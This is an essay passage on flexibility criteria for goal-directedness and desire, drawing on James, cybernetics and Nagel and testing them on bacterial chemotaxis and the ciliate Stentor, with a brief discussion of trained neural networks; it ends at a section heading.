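# Bacteria, Plants and Cells as Tests of Flexibility Criteria for Goal-Directedness and Desire

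## Goal-directedness, flexibility and desire: the terms of the question

A system is goal-directed if it tends toward a particular end state in a way that adjusts to circumstances. A falcon chasing its prey and a thermostat both fit this description, so the term does not imply a mind. Since the nineteenth century, psychologists, engineers and philosophers have tried to say what kind of adjustment matters. Most of their proposals are flexibility criteria, tests by which a system is goal-directed if it reaches the same end under varied conditions or by varied means. The people who proposed these tests were mostly thinking of animals, people and self-steering weapons, but bacteria, plants, regenerating tissues and many trained AI systems also seem to pass some of them. It remains an open question how much passing such a test shows, and whether a system that passes also wants something.

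### James's mark of mentality

In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), William James compared Romeo with iron filings. Filings near a magnet move straight to it, but if a card covers the magnet's poles, they press against the card indefinitely and never go around its edge. Romeo also heads straight for Juliet when nothing is in the way, but if there is a wall between them, he climbs it or finds another way past. James drew the same contrast between air bubbles and a frog. Bubbles rising through a pail of water get trapped under an upturned jar, although moving down slightly to the rim would free them. A frog trapped there searches until it swims down and out under the rim. The filings follow a fixed path that reaches the magnet only if nothing happens to block it, whereas Romeo has a fixed end and changes his path as often as he must to reach it.

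James drew from this his "mark and criterion" of mentality, the pursuit of future ends and the choice of means to them. By this criterion, an intelligent agent changes what it does when conditions change but still reaches the same result. James also held that the cause of this behaviour is the idea of the end, which is already active before the end exists.

Physiologists of the time were applying the behavioural part to damaged animals. If acid is put on the right knee of a headless frog, the frog wipes it off with its right foot. If that foot is amputated, the frog will often use the left one. Pflüger and Lewes argued that a mere trigger mechanism would have moved only the stump, since pulling a shotgun's right trigger does not fire the left barrel when the right one is empty. Goltz found that frogs without cerebral hemispheres could still escape from under a glass bell, and he concluded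 that the hemispheres are not the seat of a frog's intelligence. James declined to judge whether these conclusions followed. He was also cautious about plants and bodily development, because he thought their useful results might come from blind mechanism, as most of his contemporaries supposed. He thus set aside two of the cases that now most challenge his criterion.

Writers soon separated the two halves of the formula. In 1906 the neuroscientist Charles Sherrington, quoted in Garson's *Function and Teleology*, wrote that a purposive reflex is no longer evidence of any psychical process, because Darwinian theory leads one to expect a purpose in every reflex. From the 1940s onward, philosophers and engineers proposed criteria that kept James's claim about behaviour but did not require an idea of the end.

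### Feedback, targets and interacting parts

In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) set out to describe purpose in the same terms for machines and animals. They define a goal as a final condition in which the behaving object reaches a definite relation, in space or time, to some other object or event. A clock has no goal in this sense because its orderly movement leads to no final condition. A gun has no goal either, since people may use it for a purpose but can just as well fire it at random. A torpedo that homes in on a ship has a goal because signals from the ship correct its course.

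This correction is negative feedback, in which the system's distance from its goal controls its behavior and that behavior reduces the distance. In the simplest case, the correction is proportional to the distance, or error. If x is the present state, g the goal and k a positive constant, then dx/dt = k(g − x), and the error decays exponentially. The set point of such a system is the value or state it restores after a disturbance. Feedback can also fail when a machine overshoots and then corrects too hard, so that it swings wider each time and misses, much as a patient with a damaged cerebellum spills a glass of water while bringing it to the mouth.

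Rosenblueth and colleagues placed the amoeba in the same broad class as the cat. A cat runs to where the mouse is about to be, while an amoeba only follows the source it reacts to, but they treated prediction as a higher grade within the class. Their criterion is therefore liberal. It depends only on behaviour or simple feedback, so it admits organisms without nervous systems. However, they left unclear whether feedback is always required. They treated a frog's strike at a fly as purposeful, though it is too fast for any signal from the fly to correct it, but also suggested that all purposeful behaviour requires negative feedback.

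In 1950, Gerd Sommerhoff emphasised adjustment to the target. As Lee and McShea (2020) summarise him in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, a goal-directed system must modify its pattern of behaviour with respect to its target in order to attain its goal. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, gives the example of a falcon that alters its flight to match its prey's movements. In 1953, Richard Braithwaite proposed plasticity, or movement toward the goal under a variety of circumstances. A student shows plasticity when she reaches the lecture hall from the dining hall one day and from her room another. Reaching it in snow also counts, because the circumstances can vary in environmental conditions as well as in place.

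Ernest Nagel (1961, 1979) required a goal-directed system to show both persistence (staying on course, or returning to it, after a disturbance) and plasticity, and to produce them in a particular way. Tugby's *Teleology* reconstructs the definition as follows. A system S is in a goal state G and has parts A, B and C, each of which can be in various states. A "primary variation" is a change in one part that would take S out of G if the other parts stayed as they were. S is goal-directed toward G if the other parts respond to such variations in a way that keeps S in G or brings it back. The wider the range of variations the parts can compensate for, the more goal-directed the system is.

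Nagel's own example was the water content of human blood, which stays at around 90 percent. When it falls too low, the muscles release water into the blood faster; when it rises too high, the kidneys extract water faster. If the muscles released too much water and the kidneys kept working at their old rate, the level would leave its set point, but the kidneys speed up and bring it back. This process doesn't require a mind, as Nagel intended. Okasha (2022) recounts in *Goal Attributions in Biology* that Nagel rejected the view that goals depend on intentions, partly because it could not account for a tadpole's development into a frog.

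Writers disagree about how much these accounts depend on a system's inner workings. Lee and McShea class Sommerhoff and Braithwaite as behavioural theorists, and Nagel and Rosenblueth and colleagues as mechanistic ones. Yet Rosenblueth and colleagues called their own method behaviouristic and deliberately left internal structure out of it. Montévil (2017), in *Philosophical accounts of biological functions*, says that neither family is still prominent in the debate. According to Garson, philosophers of biology largely turned away from goals in the early 1970s, partly because the accounts had internal faults and partly because evolutionary ideas had come to dominate the field. Interest has since revived, and Lee and McShea now measure persistence and plasticity numerically.

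Evolutionary thinking mostly informed theories of function, and a function is not the same as a goal. Okasha discusses freshwater plankton that move up and down each day in a way that keeps the light around them roughly constant. Steady light is the state their behaviour tracks, but natural selection probably favoured the behaviour for a benefit correlated with light, such as safety from predators.

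### Four tests under one name

"Flexibility" covers several abilities, which writers classify inconsistently. Garson counts using different mechanisms to reach the same end as plasticity. Tugby's *Teleology* classifies switching to another route when something blocks the first as persistence. Since a system can have one of these abilities without the others, it is better to keep four tests separate.

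Persistence is the tendency to return toward the goal after a disturbance. In an example from Lee and McShea, the noise of a passing pod of whales draws a homing torpedo off course, and once the whales have gone it turns back toward the ship.

Plasticity is the tendency to reach the goal from many starting points or conditions. The same torpedo reaches the ship whether it is launched from the south or the west.

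Means-variability is the capacity to switch to a different kind of means when one fails, while the end stays fixed. An ordinary homing torpedo lacks it, because it can turn its rudder more or less but has no other way to steer if the rudder jams. The human body has it, since sweating may remove excess water if the kidneys fail to. Garson takes the kidney example from the philosopher David Hull, who used it to show that a system can have this kind of flexibility even if no single feedback loop governs all its responses. The biologist E. S. Russell included the same idea in his rules for directed activity, which The Nature Institute's *Goal-Directed Activity in Life* reproduces. One rule is that "the end-state is more constant than the method of reaching it".

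An experiment on rats shows the same thing in learned behaviour. *Psychological Perspectives on Behavior*, a chapter of the book *The Things We Do*, describes how D. A. Macfarlane, a student of the psychologist Edward Tolman, taught rats to swim through a maze for food. Macfarlane then installed a raised floor, so that the rats had to wade. After one run they did as well as before, although they should have had to learn the maze again if they had learned a chain of swimming movements. They had evidently learned something about where the food was, which they could use with different movements.

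The last test is whether a system has a resettable target, meaning an end state that can change while the machinery that pursues it stays the same. If someone turns a thermostat's dial from 20 to 23 °C, the same sensor and heater maintain the new value. The body does something similar in a fever, when shivering and sweating hold its temperature around a higher set point. The idea is about as old as the modern study of self-regulation. According to *A Recapitulation of the Theory with a Forecast of Several Extensions*, the scientist who named homeostasis pointed out that demands on a system might alter the value it seeks. The test is useful only if some part of the system holds the target. A cup of coffee also settles at a new temperature if someone heats the room, but the room sets that temperature, not any part of the coffee.

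James's filings do rather well on these criteria. They return to the magnet when pulled off and released, and they reach it from any side if they start within range. They fail only when they need another means of reaching it. James's contrast was about means-variability, whereas the later criteria mostly concern persistence and plasticity, so a system can do well on those without varying its means as Romeo does. The same four tests apply to the swimming bacterium, the foraging plant, the regenerating tissue and the trained network, and passing one does not guarantee passing another.

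### Criteria that admit too much, or too little

The usual complaint against flexibility criteria is overbreadth, meaning that they admit cases they were meant to exclude. Almost any physical system that settles into equilibrium is an example. A pendulum comes to rest at its lowest point from any starting height, a ball settles at the bottom of a bowl, and a stretched elastic solid recovers its shape. Coffee cools to room temperature whether it starts at 90 °C or 60 °C, and cools again if someone reheats it. To a good approximation, it obeys the feedback equation given above, with the room's temperature as g, so the equation alone cannot distinguish cooling coffee from a thermostat.

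Sommerhoff and Nagel tried to exclude such cases by requiring that the controlling variables be independent, meaning that each could vary while the others stayed the same. The rates at which the muscles release water and the kidneys remove it meet this condition, because only the body's structure links them. The coffee's rate of heat loss does not, because physical law ties it to the difference in temperature. Okasha finds the requirement somewhat obscure. Tugby doubts that it was the right move, because if goal-directedness comes in degrees, one could accept the ball in the bowl as a very weak case.

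We can fault a definition of goal-directedness as too broad only if we already know which cases it should include. Okasha observes that Nagel and his contemporaries assumed they knew, and tested their definitions against a list of cases they thought obvious. This works tolerably for pendulums, but it helps much less with a bacterium or a neural network, because people disagree about whether these belong on the list.

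Israel Scheffler raised the opposite worry in 1959, that feedback accounts leave out things that plainly have goals. People have searched for the Holy Grail and the philosopher's stone, but neither exists, so no feedback from the goal can have guided the search. Scheffler also described a cat crouching at a mousehole from which nothing emerges. Its posture fits the goal of catching a mouse, but it would also fit the goal of catching a bird, and the behaviour alone does not settle which goal the cat has. A natural reply is that the cat would have pounced had a mouse appeared. According to Garson, others have answered that an internal representation of the goal governs the system, whether or not the goal is ever reached. This answer brings back something like James's idea of the end, and it requires an explanation of what makes an inner state a representation.

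### From having a goal to wanting it

According to the simplest action-based theory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) states it, an organism desires p if it is disposed to act so as to bring about p. Nora desires tea because she is disposed to get herself some, and her pleasure at the thought of it is an effect of the desire, not part of it. A system that returns to its course after a disturbance and reaches the same end from many starting points seems to be disposed to act so as to bring about that end. Anyone who accepts both a liberal criterion for goals and the simple theory of desire is therefore close to saying that an amoeba wants what it follows. The theory excludes a torpedo only because it is restricted to organisms, and it includes no argument for that restriction. It is also too broad when applied to people, since it implies that a woman who tends to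 stutter desires to stutter. For such reasons, many philosophers prefer a version in which the organism is disposed to do whatever it believes will bring about p, which makes belief a condition of desire. Fuller theories add or substitute other conditions, such as pleasure or a form of learning.

### Brainless organisms and trained systems

Two bodies of work have made this more than a puzzle about definitions. One is basal cognition, a research programme that studies sensing, memory and problem-solving in organisms and tissues without brains. Its proponents, among them Pamela Lyon and Michael Levin, hold that cells had these capacities long before neurons evolved, and that they relied on ion channels and chemical signalling networks that nervous systems later took over. Many go further and say that what a bacterium or a regenerating tissue does is literally cognition, simpler than an animal's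 but of the same general kind. Critics can accept the findings about cells and still regard words such as "memory" and "decision" as loose descriptions of chemistry. Much of the evidence has the form James made familiar, in which experimenters change the conditions or remove a part and see whether the organism still reaches the same end.

The other body of work concerns AI systems, where "trained" has a specific meaning. An artificial neural network's behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable values, called weights, which training sets automatically. The network produces outputs, a formula scores them, and an algorithm repeatedly makes small adjustments to the weights to improve the score. For a language model, the score at first measures how well the model predicts the next piece of text. In later rounds, it often reflects whether people approve of an answer or a finished task,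 or whether the result passes automatic checks. The weights usually stay fixed once training ends and people start using the system.

The goal-directedness of a training procedure is different from that of the system it produces, though the two are easily confused. Training drives the score toward a good value from many different random starting weights, so training itself shows a kind of plasticity, but this doesn't show that the finished network pursues the score or anything else. A network that labels photographs takes in an image, puts out a label and stops. If the label is wrong, nothing in the network detects the error or tries again. A network that steers a robot across a cluttered room does meet obstacles while it runs, and an experimenter can block the robot's path or break one of its motors and see what it does. Even then, the end it steers toward may differ from the one that training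 rewarded, just as the plankton's behaviour tracks light although the benefit comes from something else.

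## Recovering from disturbance and starting from anywhere: bacteria that swim up gradients

The bacterium *Escherichia coli*, like a homing torpedo, seems to show persistence and plasticity when it swims toward amino acids and sugars. Biologists call this behaviour chemotaxis, and they understand the proteins that produce it well enough to ask exactly what the cell's feedback restores.

### How the cell climbs

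A swimming *E. coli* alternates between runs, in which it moves roughly straight ahead, and tumbles, which point it in a random new direction. It can change how often it tumbles, but it can't steer toward food. If it tumbles less often while the concentration of an attractant is rising, its runs up the gradient last longer than its runs down, and over many runs it drifts upward.

Barkai and Leibler (1997), in *Robustness in simple biochemical networks*, describe the reactions that link attractant to tumbling. Receptors on the cell's surface bind attractant. Each receptor forms a complex with CheA, a kinase (an enzyme that attaches phosphate groups to other proteins). While CheA is active, it attaches phosphate to a messenger protein called CheY. The resulting CheY-P binds to the motors that drive the cell's flagella and makes the cell tumble. When attractant binds to a receptor, CheA becomes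 less active, less CheY-P reaches the motors, and the run continues.

With only these reactions, a cell in a rich, uniform broth would almost stop tumbling and could hardly respond to a further rise. A slower pair of reactions prevents this. The enzyme CheR attaches methyl groups to the receptors, which makes CheA more active, and the enzyme CheB removes them. After a rise in attractant suppresses CheA, methyl groups build up over the following minutes until CheA is as active as before. After a fall in attractant, CheB removes the extra methyl groups.

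Biologists often call this methylation the cell's memory, which is accurate in a limited sense. The number of methyl groups reflects the concentration a short while ago, but the cell keeps no record of separate past events. The number of occupied receptors reflects the concentration now, so CheA's activity depends on how the two numbers compare. In Barkai and Leibler's model, a change of less than one percent per second in the share of occupied receptors is enough to make the cell drift at about a micrometre per second.

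*E. coli* is the simple case. Hamadeh, Roberts and colleagues (2011) point out in *Feedback Control Architecture and the Bacterial Chemotaxis Network* that most bacteria have several versions of these proteins and more complex pathways.

### What the feedback holds steady

CheA's activity returns almost exactly to its old level after a change in attractant, and earlier models had explained this by assuming that the reaction rates were finely tuned to one another. Barkai and Leibler showed that the arrangement of the circuit could explain it without fine tuning, provided that CheR works at a constant rate and CheB acts only on active receptors. In simplified form, if M is the amount of methylated receptor and A is the activity, then

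dM/dt = V_R − V_B · A/(K + A)

Here V_R and V_B are the maximum rates of CheR and CheB, and K is the activity at which CheB works at half its maximum rate. Methylation stops changing only when the two terms are equal, and this happens at

A* = K · V_R/(V_B − V_R)

as long as V_B is larger than V_R. The concentration of attractant does not appear in this formula. If K = 1, V_R = 1 and V_B = 3 in arbitrary units, the activity settles at 0.5 in a weak solution of aspartate and also in a much stronger one. The stronger solution changes how much methylation it takes to reach that activity, but not the activity itself.

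Engineers call this arrangement integral feedback, and Yi, Huang and colleagues (2000), in *Robust perfect adaptation in bacterial chemotaxis through integral feedback control*, traced the exactness of bacterial adaptation to it. Close to the steady state, the equation for methylation reduces to dM/dt = k(A* − A), so that

M(t) = M(0) + k ∫ (A* − A) dt

Methylation is thus a running total of past errors. The proportional feedback described earlier, dx/dt = k(g − x), responds only to the present error, so under a lasting push of size p it settles at g + p/k instead of its target g. An integral controller, which responds to the running total, cannot settle there because any remaining error keeps adding to the total. A bacterium that swims into a richer region and stays there is under a lasting push of this kind.

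Adaptation also stays precise when the circuit's parts change. Barkai and Leibler took a model cell that adapted perfectly and randomly doubled or halved all its rate constants and enzyme amounts. More than 80 percent of the altered models still came within 15 percent of perfect adaptation. Alon, Surette and colleagues then varied the amounts of the proteins in living cells. The cells' steady behaviour and adaptation time changed a great deal, but they still returned to their own steady state just as precisely.

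This circuit fits Nagel's definition of a goal-directed system fairly well. A rise in attractant would move CheA away from its steady activity if methylation stayed the same, but methylation changes and restores that activity. The experiments with altered protein levels confirm that the enzymes controlling methylation can also vary independently of the attractant, so the circuit meets the independence requirement, which cooling coffee does not.

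However, the circuit's set point is a level of kinase activity, not a place or an amount of food. Once cells have adapted to a uniform broth, their CheA is equally active and they tumble equally often whether the broth is rich or poor, so the feedback does not reflect that cells in the rich broth are better off.

The climbing comes from the circuit's lag. Suppose that activity rises with methylation and falls with the signal s from bound attractant, so that A = aM − bs, where a and b are positive constants. Then

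dA/dt = ak(A* − A) − b · ds/dt

If the signal rises steadily, the activity settles below A*, by b(ds/dt)/(ak). The faster the signal rises along the cell's path, the further CheA stays below its set point, and the longer the cell keeps running. *Optimal Noise Filtering in the Chemotactic Response of Escherichia coli* therefore describes the loop as a differentiator with a filter: its output follows the signal's rate of change, with brief fluctuations smoothed out. The signal is also roughly logarithmic, according to *Autonomous and Assisted Control for Synthetic Microbiology*, so a rise from 10 to 11 units has about the same effect as a rise from 100 to 110.

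When a cell is making progress up a gradient, its feedback has therefore not caught up with the rising concentration. Dufour, Fu and colleagues (2014) point out in *Limits of Feedback Control in Bacterial Chemotaxis* that integral feedback guarantees a return to the resting level only when the input stays constant, but a swimming cell keeps changing its own input. An observer could thus name two goals. One is steady kinase activity, which the feedback restores, and the other is a higher concentration of attractant, which the cell tends to reach although no part of it stores a target concentration. The homing torpedo is different because the error its feedback reduces is its deviation from the ship.

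### Fifty-two good moves in a hundred

Lee and McShea measured how persistent and how plastic the climbing is. Their formula for persistence is

P = (G/N − R)/(1 − R)

where N is the number of moves, G is the number of "good" moves, which bring the system closer to the goal, and R is the share of good moves that a randomly moving object would make in the same surroundings. A random mover scores 0, and a system that always moves closer scores 1. On an open line R is 0.5. Walls change it, since they rule out some moves. In a corner from which every possible move leads closer to the goal, R is 1 and persistence has no value.

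Lee and McShea treat persistence as a bias toward the goal from wherever the system is, however it got there, so this calculation doesn't require anyone to push the system off course. That is reasonable for a bacterium, because every tumble is a disturbance.

Their measure of plasticity departs further from the tradition. Nagel and Sommerhoff had asked whether a system reaches its goal from various starting points, but on a line or a plane even a random walker gets there eventually. Lee and McShea therefore measure how directly it goes. They plot the median length of the path against the starting distance, fit a straight line, and define plasticity as

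Q = 1/slope

A system that always goes straight to its goal has a slope of 1 and a plasticity of 1. If each extra metre of starting distance adds two metres to the path, plasticity is 0.5.

The data came from Remy Colin and Victor Sourjik, whose group had filmed *E. coli* in a narrow channel with a linear gradient of an attractant called MeAsp. Lee and McShea recorded each cell's position along the gradient every half second, counted a move toward higher concentration as good, and divided the camera's view into eleven bands. In the nine bands away from the two ends, persistence was between 0.03 and 0.05. In a typical band, 13,309 of the cells' 25,583 moves were good, or 52%, which gives a persistence of (0.52 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.04.

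This bias is very small but unlikely to be due to chance. With 25,000 independent moves, 0.04 would lie about six standard errors from zero. Successive moves within a run are not independent, so the true margin is narrower, but all nine bands show the same bias. Its size also depends on the half-second interval between the positions compared. Random turns tend to cancel out over time while the drift adds up, so comparing positions a minute apart should give a larger share of good moves.

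To measure plasticity, Lee and McShea drew a line across the channel and treated it as the goal. With the line at position 300, the slope was 1.40 and plasticity was 0.714. With the line at position 100, where the concentration was higher, the slope was 1.99 and plasticity was 0.502. They take the difference as a sign that plasticity varies with concentration. But the lines were arbitrary and the concentration kept rising beyond them, so nothing about them would make the cells stop there. The figures show how directly the cells moved up the gradient, but do not show whether they would reach an end state and stay in it.

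They also depend on which cells the analysis left out. Lee and McShea discarded every track that lasted less than two seconds. Near the high-concentration end, a cell swimming up soon leaves the camera's view, so its track is likely to be too short, while a cell swimming down stays in the data. Lee and McShea think this explains why persistence was about zero in the band at that end. The bias is reversed at the other end, where persistence was 0.157.

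The selection is more worrying for plasticity, because the calculation includes only cells that crossed the line while the camera was following them. It leaves out cells that wandered for a long time without crossing, and a disproportionate share of those probably started further away. Lee and McShea see no reason to expect a systematic error in the slope, and they note that medians resist outliers, but using a median does not correct for missing paths. If the longest paths are missing mainly at the greater distances, the true slope is steeper than the one they report, and the true plasticity is lower. They also measured only movement along the channel, so the path lengths exclude sideways swimming.

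Lee and McShea applied the same formulas to a person searching for a hidden heat source by moving one finger along a grid on a metal plate. Across 40 runs, persistence ranged from 0.08 to 0.47, excluding the greatest distances, which had few data. It was highest within about four grid units of the source, where the person could usually feel the warmth. Plasticity was 0.176. Taken at face value, these numbers would mean the bacterium was much less persistent than the person but three or four times as plastic.

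Lee and McShea reject this comparison. Goal-directedness, like biological fitness, depends on both the organism and its surroundings, and the bacteria's surroundings had little in common with the person's. They note that a person immersed in a solution of MeAsp would mainly be trying not to drown. The measurements also differed. The person often started too far away to feel any heat and had to search blindly at first. The grid allowed no diagonal steps, but Lee and McShea measured the starting distance in a straight line, so even someone who knew where the source was could have scored below 1.

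The same differences weaken another of Lee and McShea's conclusions, that persistence and plasticity are partly independent. In principle, one can certainly be high while the other is low. For example, someone who zigzags toward a door, getting slightly closer with nearly every step, is persistent but takes a long route. Lee and McShea also cite their results, in which the bacterium has low persistence and high plasticity and the person has the reverse. But if the two experiments are too different to compare, this contrast is weak evidence that the properties are partly independent in nature.

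The scores also cannot establish that something has a goal. A stone sinking through still water gets closer to the bottom with every move and takes the shortest path, so it would score 1 on both measures. Lee and McShea set no threshold, and they intend the measures for systems that people already agree are goal-directed.

### How much of the signal the cell uses

The cell's persistence is low partly because its turns are random and partly because little of the available information about the gradient reaches its motors. In 1977, Howard Berg and Edward Purcell calculated how accurately a cell could measure a concentration by counting the molecules that diffuse to it. The smallest possible relative error is roughly 1/√(DacT), where D is the diffusion coefficient of the molecules, a is the cell's radius, c is the concentration and T is the time spent counting. Their analysis suggested that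 *E. coli* comes close to this limit, and biologists long believed this.

Recent work contradicts this. In *Chemotaxing E. coli do not count single molecules*, Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues (2024) calculated how much useful information the arriving molecules could provide, then measured how much of it the signalling pathway encodes in single cells. The cells encoded about a hundredth of what the physical limit allows, mainly because of random fluctuations in their own signal processing. *Robust chemotaxis beyond sensing limits* (2026) also reports that cells encode about one percent of the available information. Even so, an ideal cell would drift up the gradient only a few times faster, according to *Is E. coli good at chemotaxis?* (2026).

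This makes little difference to the flexibility criteria, since a bacterium that climbs slowly can still be persistent and plastic. But it does remove one reason for crediting the bacterium with something more. The measured *E. coli* cells extract far less information from their surroundings than physics allows. If they had extracted nearly all of it, someone might have compared their swimming to skilled inference from evidence.

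### Climbing toward something that is not food

In Lee and McShea's data, *E. coli* swam up gradients of the attractant MeAsp even though the cells cannot metabolise it. MeAsp resembles the amino acid aspartate closely enough to bind to the same receptor.

Experiments on bacteria help with the difficulty that Scheffler raised about the cat at the mousehole. Experimenters can separate the bacterium's candidate goals by offering something that binds to the receptor but does not feed the cell. The cell follows it, so its behaviour tracks the signal from the receptor, and food is only the likely reason the behaviour evolved. The plankton that keep the light around them constant are a similar case.

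Decoys fool animals too, and a trout that takes an artificial fly is still trying to eat. But a trout can spit the fly out, which is evidence that it was after food and not just anything that looks like a fly. The circuit described above has no counterpart to spitting out. CheA responds to the binding of MeAsp, and methylation adjusts to it, whether or not the cell gains any nourishment.

Even for natural substances, attraction only loosely matches nutritional value. Desmond (2023), in *The Deliberation Model of Organismic Agency*, cites a 2022 review by Keegstra and colleagues, which found that bacteria often swim strongly toward compounds of little nutritional value and only weakly toward some very nutritious ones. Aspartate and serine do little for the growth of *E. coli* but attract it strongly, perhaps because they tend to occur where other food is plentiful. Chemotaxis may also have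 benefits besides feeding, such as helping bacteria spread into new territory.

Some bacterial swimming does depend on metabolism. *E. coli* has a receptor called Aer that responds to the state of the cell's respiration, so changes in energy supply can affect how often the cell tumbles. Aer and another receptor, Tsr, govern the response to oxygen, which can attract or repel the cell. This ties the cell's movements more closely to its needs than the aspartate receptor does. However, Aer acts through the same kinase and the same tumbles, so it adds a stimulus but no new kind of response. The cells in the channel also climbed toward MeAsp despite having Aer.

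### Agent or selected mechanism

Some philosophers have argued that bacteria are very simple agents. Fulda (2017), in *Natural Agency*, argues that something can be an agent without cognition. Single cells, he argues, adapt too well to be mere machines, but they lack the open-ended responsiveness to reasons that cognitive agents have. He rejects what he calls the Cartesian view, that only something with cognition can be an agent. On that view, pursuing a goal involves representing the goal and the means to it, roughly as desires and beliefs do. Anyone who accepts it has to say either that *E. coli* is a mere automaton or that it has a full-blown mind.

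Fulda proposes instead that an agent is something that responds to affordances, the opportunities its surroundings offer for attaining its goals. Agency in this sense comes in degrees, and bacteria have a little of it. *Bacteria Cognition and Natural Agency*, an earlier conference abstract (Fulda 2013), distinguishes cognitive agents from other natural agents. All natural agents have biological goals, but only cognitive agents can also pursue goals that aren't biological.

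MeAsp is a problem for this account. Swimming toward it does not benefit the cell biologically, but that hardly makes the cell a cognitive agent, since it shows no capacity to set its biological goals aside. MeAsp is also hard to describe as an opportunity. Fulda could say that the cell is responding to what is normally a sign of food but is misleading here. Something must then make food the goal and MeAsp the mistake, and the swimming looks the same in both cases. The obvious candidate is the receptor's evolutionary history. But then an organism's present behaviour is not enough to determine its goals, although Fulda defines agency as a capacity visible in an organism's overall behaviour.

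Chemotaxis also gives little support to the claim that bacteria are too adaptive to be machines. A short equation explains the most impressive part of the cell's adjustment, and engineers routinely build the same kind of feedback loop into machines. Fulda may have in mind everything a bacterium does, but then chemotaxis alone cannot establish the claim.

Desmond makes this kind of objection. If natural selection has produced a mechanism that turns certain chemical signals into certain movements, then the mechanism explains the swimming, and the organism as a whole doesn't cause its own behaviour any more than a robot lawnmower does. Desmond writes the behaviour as B = f(Γ), where Γ is the combination of sensory inputs. If an algorithm could compute f, selection could have set the response to each combination in advance. *Biological agency* extends the objection to organisms generally, on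 the grounds that feedback mechanisms evolve through natural selection.

Desmond accepts that such behaviour is directed toward a goal but denies that this is enough for agency. On this view, agency requires deliberation, in a sense that does not require a mind. A grazing gazelle cannot both keep eating and flee an approaching lion. It has inherited a tendency to do each, and neither always takes priority, so the gazelle itself has to settle which to do, perhaps by moving a little and watching what the lion does. By contrast, when a rock balanced on a ledge falls to one side or the other, the wind determines which.

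Bacteria can face conflicts of this kind. Aspartate attracts *E. coli* through a receptor called Tar, and some metal ions repel it through the same receptor. Serine attracts it through another receptor, Tsr, and leucine repels it through Tsr too. The receptors sit in arrays, where the state of one can influence the output of the whole array. Cells sometimes pause when the signals conflict. Desmond leaves open whether the individual cell resolves the conflict or natural selection has already resolved it. Desmond suggests that one piece of evidence for the cell's role would be an array whose exact make-up is peculiar to that cell and not inherited.

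That evidence would be weak. Genetically identical *E. coli* already differ in how often they tumble at rest and in how quickly they adapt. Barkai and Leibler attribute this variation to chance differences in the number of CheR molecules, of which each cell has very few. Such differences may mean that selection did not fix what a particular cell does, but not that the cell weighed one goal against another. Desmond relies on the same distinction elsewhere, counting a choice made without any decisive input as noise rather than deliberation.

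### The bacterium on the four tests

*E. coli* passes the test of persistence most clearly in its kinase activity, which returns almost exactly to its set point after a lasting change in attractant. Its movement up gradients passes only statistically, because over half a second a cell is nearly as likely to move down the gradient as up it, and its tendency to climb shows only over many moves.

The bacterium also meets the plasticity criterion, within limits. Adaptation keeps its receptors from saturating, so it can climb a gradient from a wide range of background concentrations. In uniform surroundings there is no gradient to follow and it wanders at random, much as iron filings too far from a magnet stay where they are.

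The bacterium has almost no means-variability, although James's example might suggest otherwise. A wall between the cell and a source of attractant would probably not stop it permanently the way the card stops the filings. The attractant has to diffuse around the edge of the wall to reach the cell, so the gradient leads back around that edge, and random tumbles would keep the cell from pressing against one spot. But the cell would get around the wall by changing how often it tumbles, as it always does. If its motors stopped responding to CheY-P, it would have no other way to climb the gradient, like a torpedo with a jammed rudder.

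Whether the bacterium has a resettable target depends on which goal is meant. The steady activity of CheA can change while the circuit stays the same. In the numerical example above, a cell that made more CheR, so that V_R rose from 1 to 1.5, would settle at an activity of 1 instead of 0.5 and would still return to that level after every disturbance. Barkai and Leibler suggest that cells could control their activity in this way over long periods. But a new set point changes only how often the cell tumbles in its steady state. Its receptors determine what it climbs toward, and they are part of the machinery that does the climbing.

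## Changing and choosing means: the ciliate Stentor and foraging plants

*E. coli* has only one means of reaching richer surroundings, whereas James's Romeo stops walking and climbs when he meets a wall. To pass this kind of test, a system needs at least two kinds of means to the same end, and it must stop using one because it is failing. A washing machine doesn't meet the second condition, because it moves from washing to rinsing to spinning on a timer, whether or not the clothes are clean.

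The best-known candidate among organisms without nervous systems is a single cell.

### Four ways to avoid a jet of powder

*Stentor roeseli* is a trumpet-shaped, single-celled pond organism just large enough to see with the naked eye. It is a ciliate, which means it has rows of tiny beating hairs called cilia. It usually anchors itself to algal debris with a holdfast of mucus, and the cilia around its wide end sweep food into its mouth.

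In the early twentieth century, the zoologist Herbert Spencer Jennings used a pipette to squirt a red powder called carmine at *Stentor* cells. His *Behavior of the Lower Organisms* (1906) describes a series of responses, which Science News summarises. The cell first bent away from the powder. If the powder kept coming, it changed the beat of its cilia and drove water out of its mouth. Next it contracted, and finally it broke loose and left. These four different responses to one stimulus were hard to reconcile with an influential view of the time, which the physiologist Jacques Loeb championed. According to *Reconsidering the evidence for learning in single cells*, Loeb explained the movements of such organisms as direct reactions to light, chemicals or other forces that reach one side more strongly than the other.

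*A Complex Hierarchy of Avoidance Behaviors in a Single-Cell Eukaryote* (Dexter, Prabakaran and Gunawardena, 2019) recounts why later researchers dismissed Jennings's observations. In 1967 Reynierse and Walsh tried to re-examine his results but could not obtain *S. roeseli*, so they used *Stentor coeruleus*, a relative that tends to swim rather than stay in place. It swam away soon after the carmine reached it, and biologists concluded that nobody could reproduce the sequence.

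Dexter and colleagues went back to the right species, which a supplier had collected from a pond on an English golf course. Their cells rarely responded to carmine, so the team tried alumina, glass and sand before settling on plastic beads two thousandths of a millimetre across, in a weak solution of the poison sodium azide. They placed a fine glass needle near the cell's mouth, released the beads through it in pulses by opening a tap, and waited until the cell seemed to be at rest before the next pulse. They filmed about 70 cells on 18 days.

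Few cells went through all four responses in Jennings's order. One cell contracted at the first pulse. At the second, it changed the beat of its cilia, contracted twice, changed the beat again and contracted twice more. It behaved as Jennings would have expected only after the third pulse, when it changed its beat, bent, contracted and left.

Still, the cells showed a clear tendency to respond mildly before contracting. Dexter and colleagues counted bending and ciliary changes as one mild response because they often happened together. Of the 44 cells that both gave a mild response and contracted, 40 gave the mild response first. If the order were random, about 22 would have done so, and 40 is more than five standard deviations above that. The cells that detached also numbered 44, and some of them were in the first group. All of them had contracted beforehand, and 30 had also given a mild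 response.

These figures are not equally informative. Detachment has to come last because the cell swims away. For the 30 out of 44, Dexter and colleagues used an arbitrary baseline, that a cell would show a mild response half the time by chance. The order of mild responses and contractions is the more reliable result. About one cell in seven showed one of the four behaviours, nearly always a mild one, before any beads arrived, so some of the mild responses would have occurred anyway, but too few to explain 40 out of 44.

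### A series of fallbacks or a longer reflex

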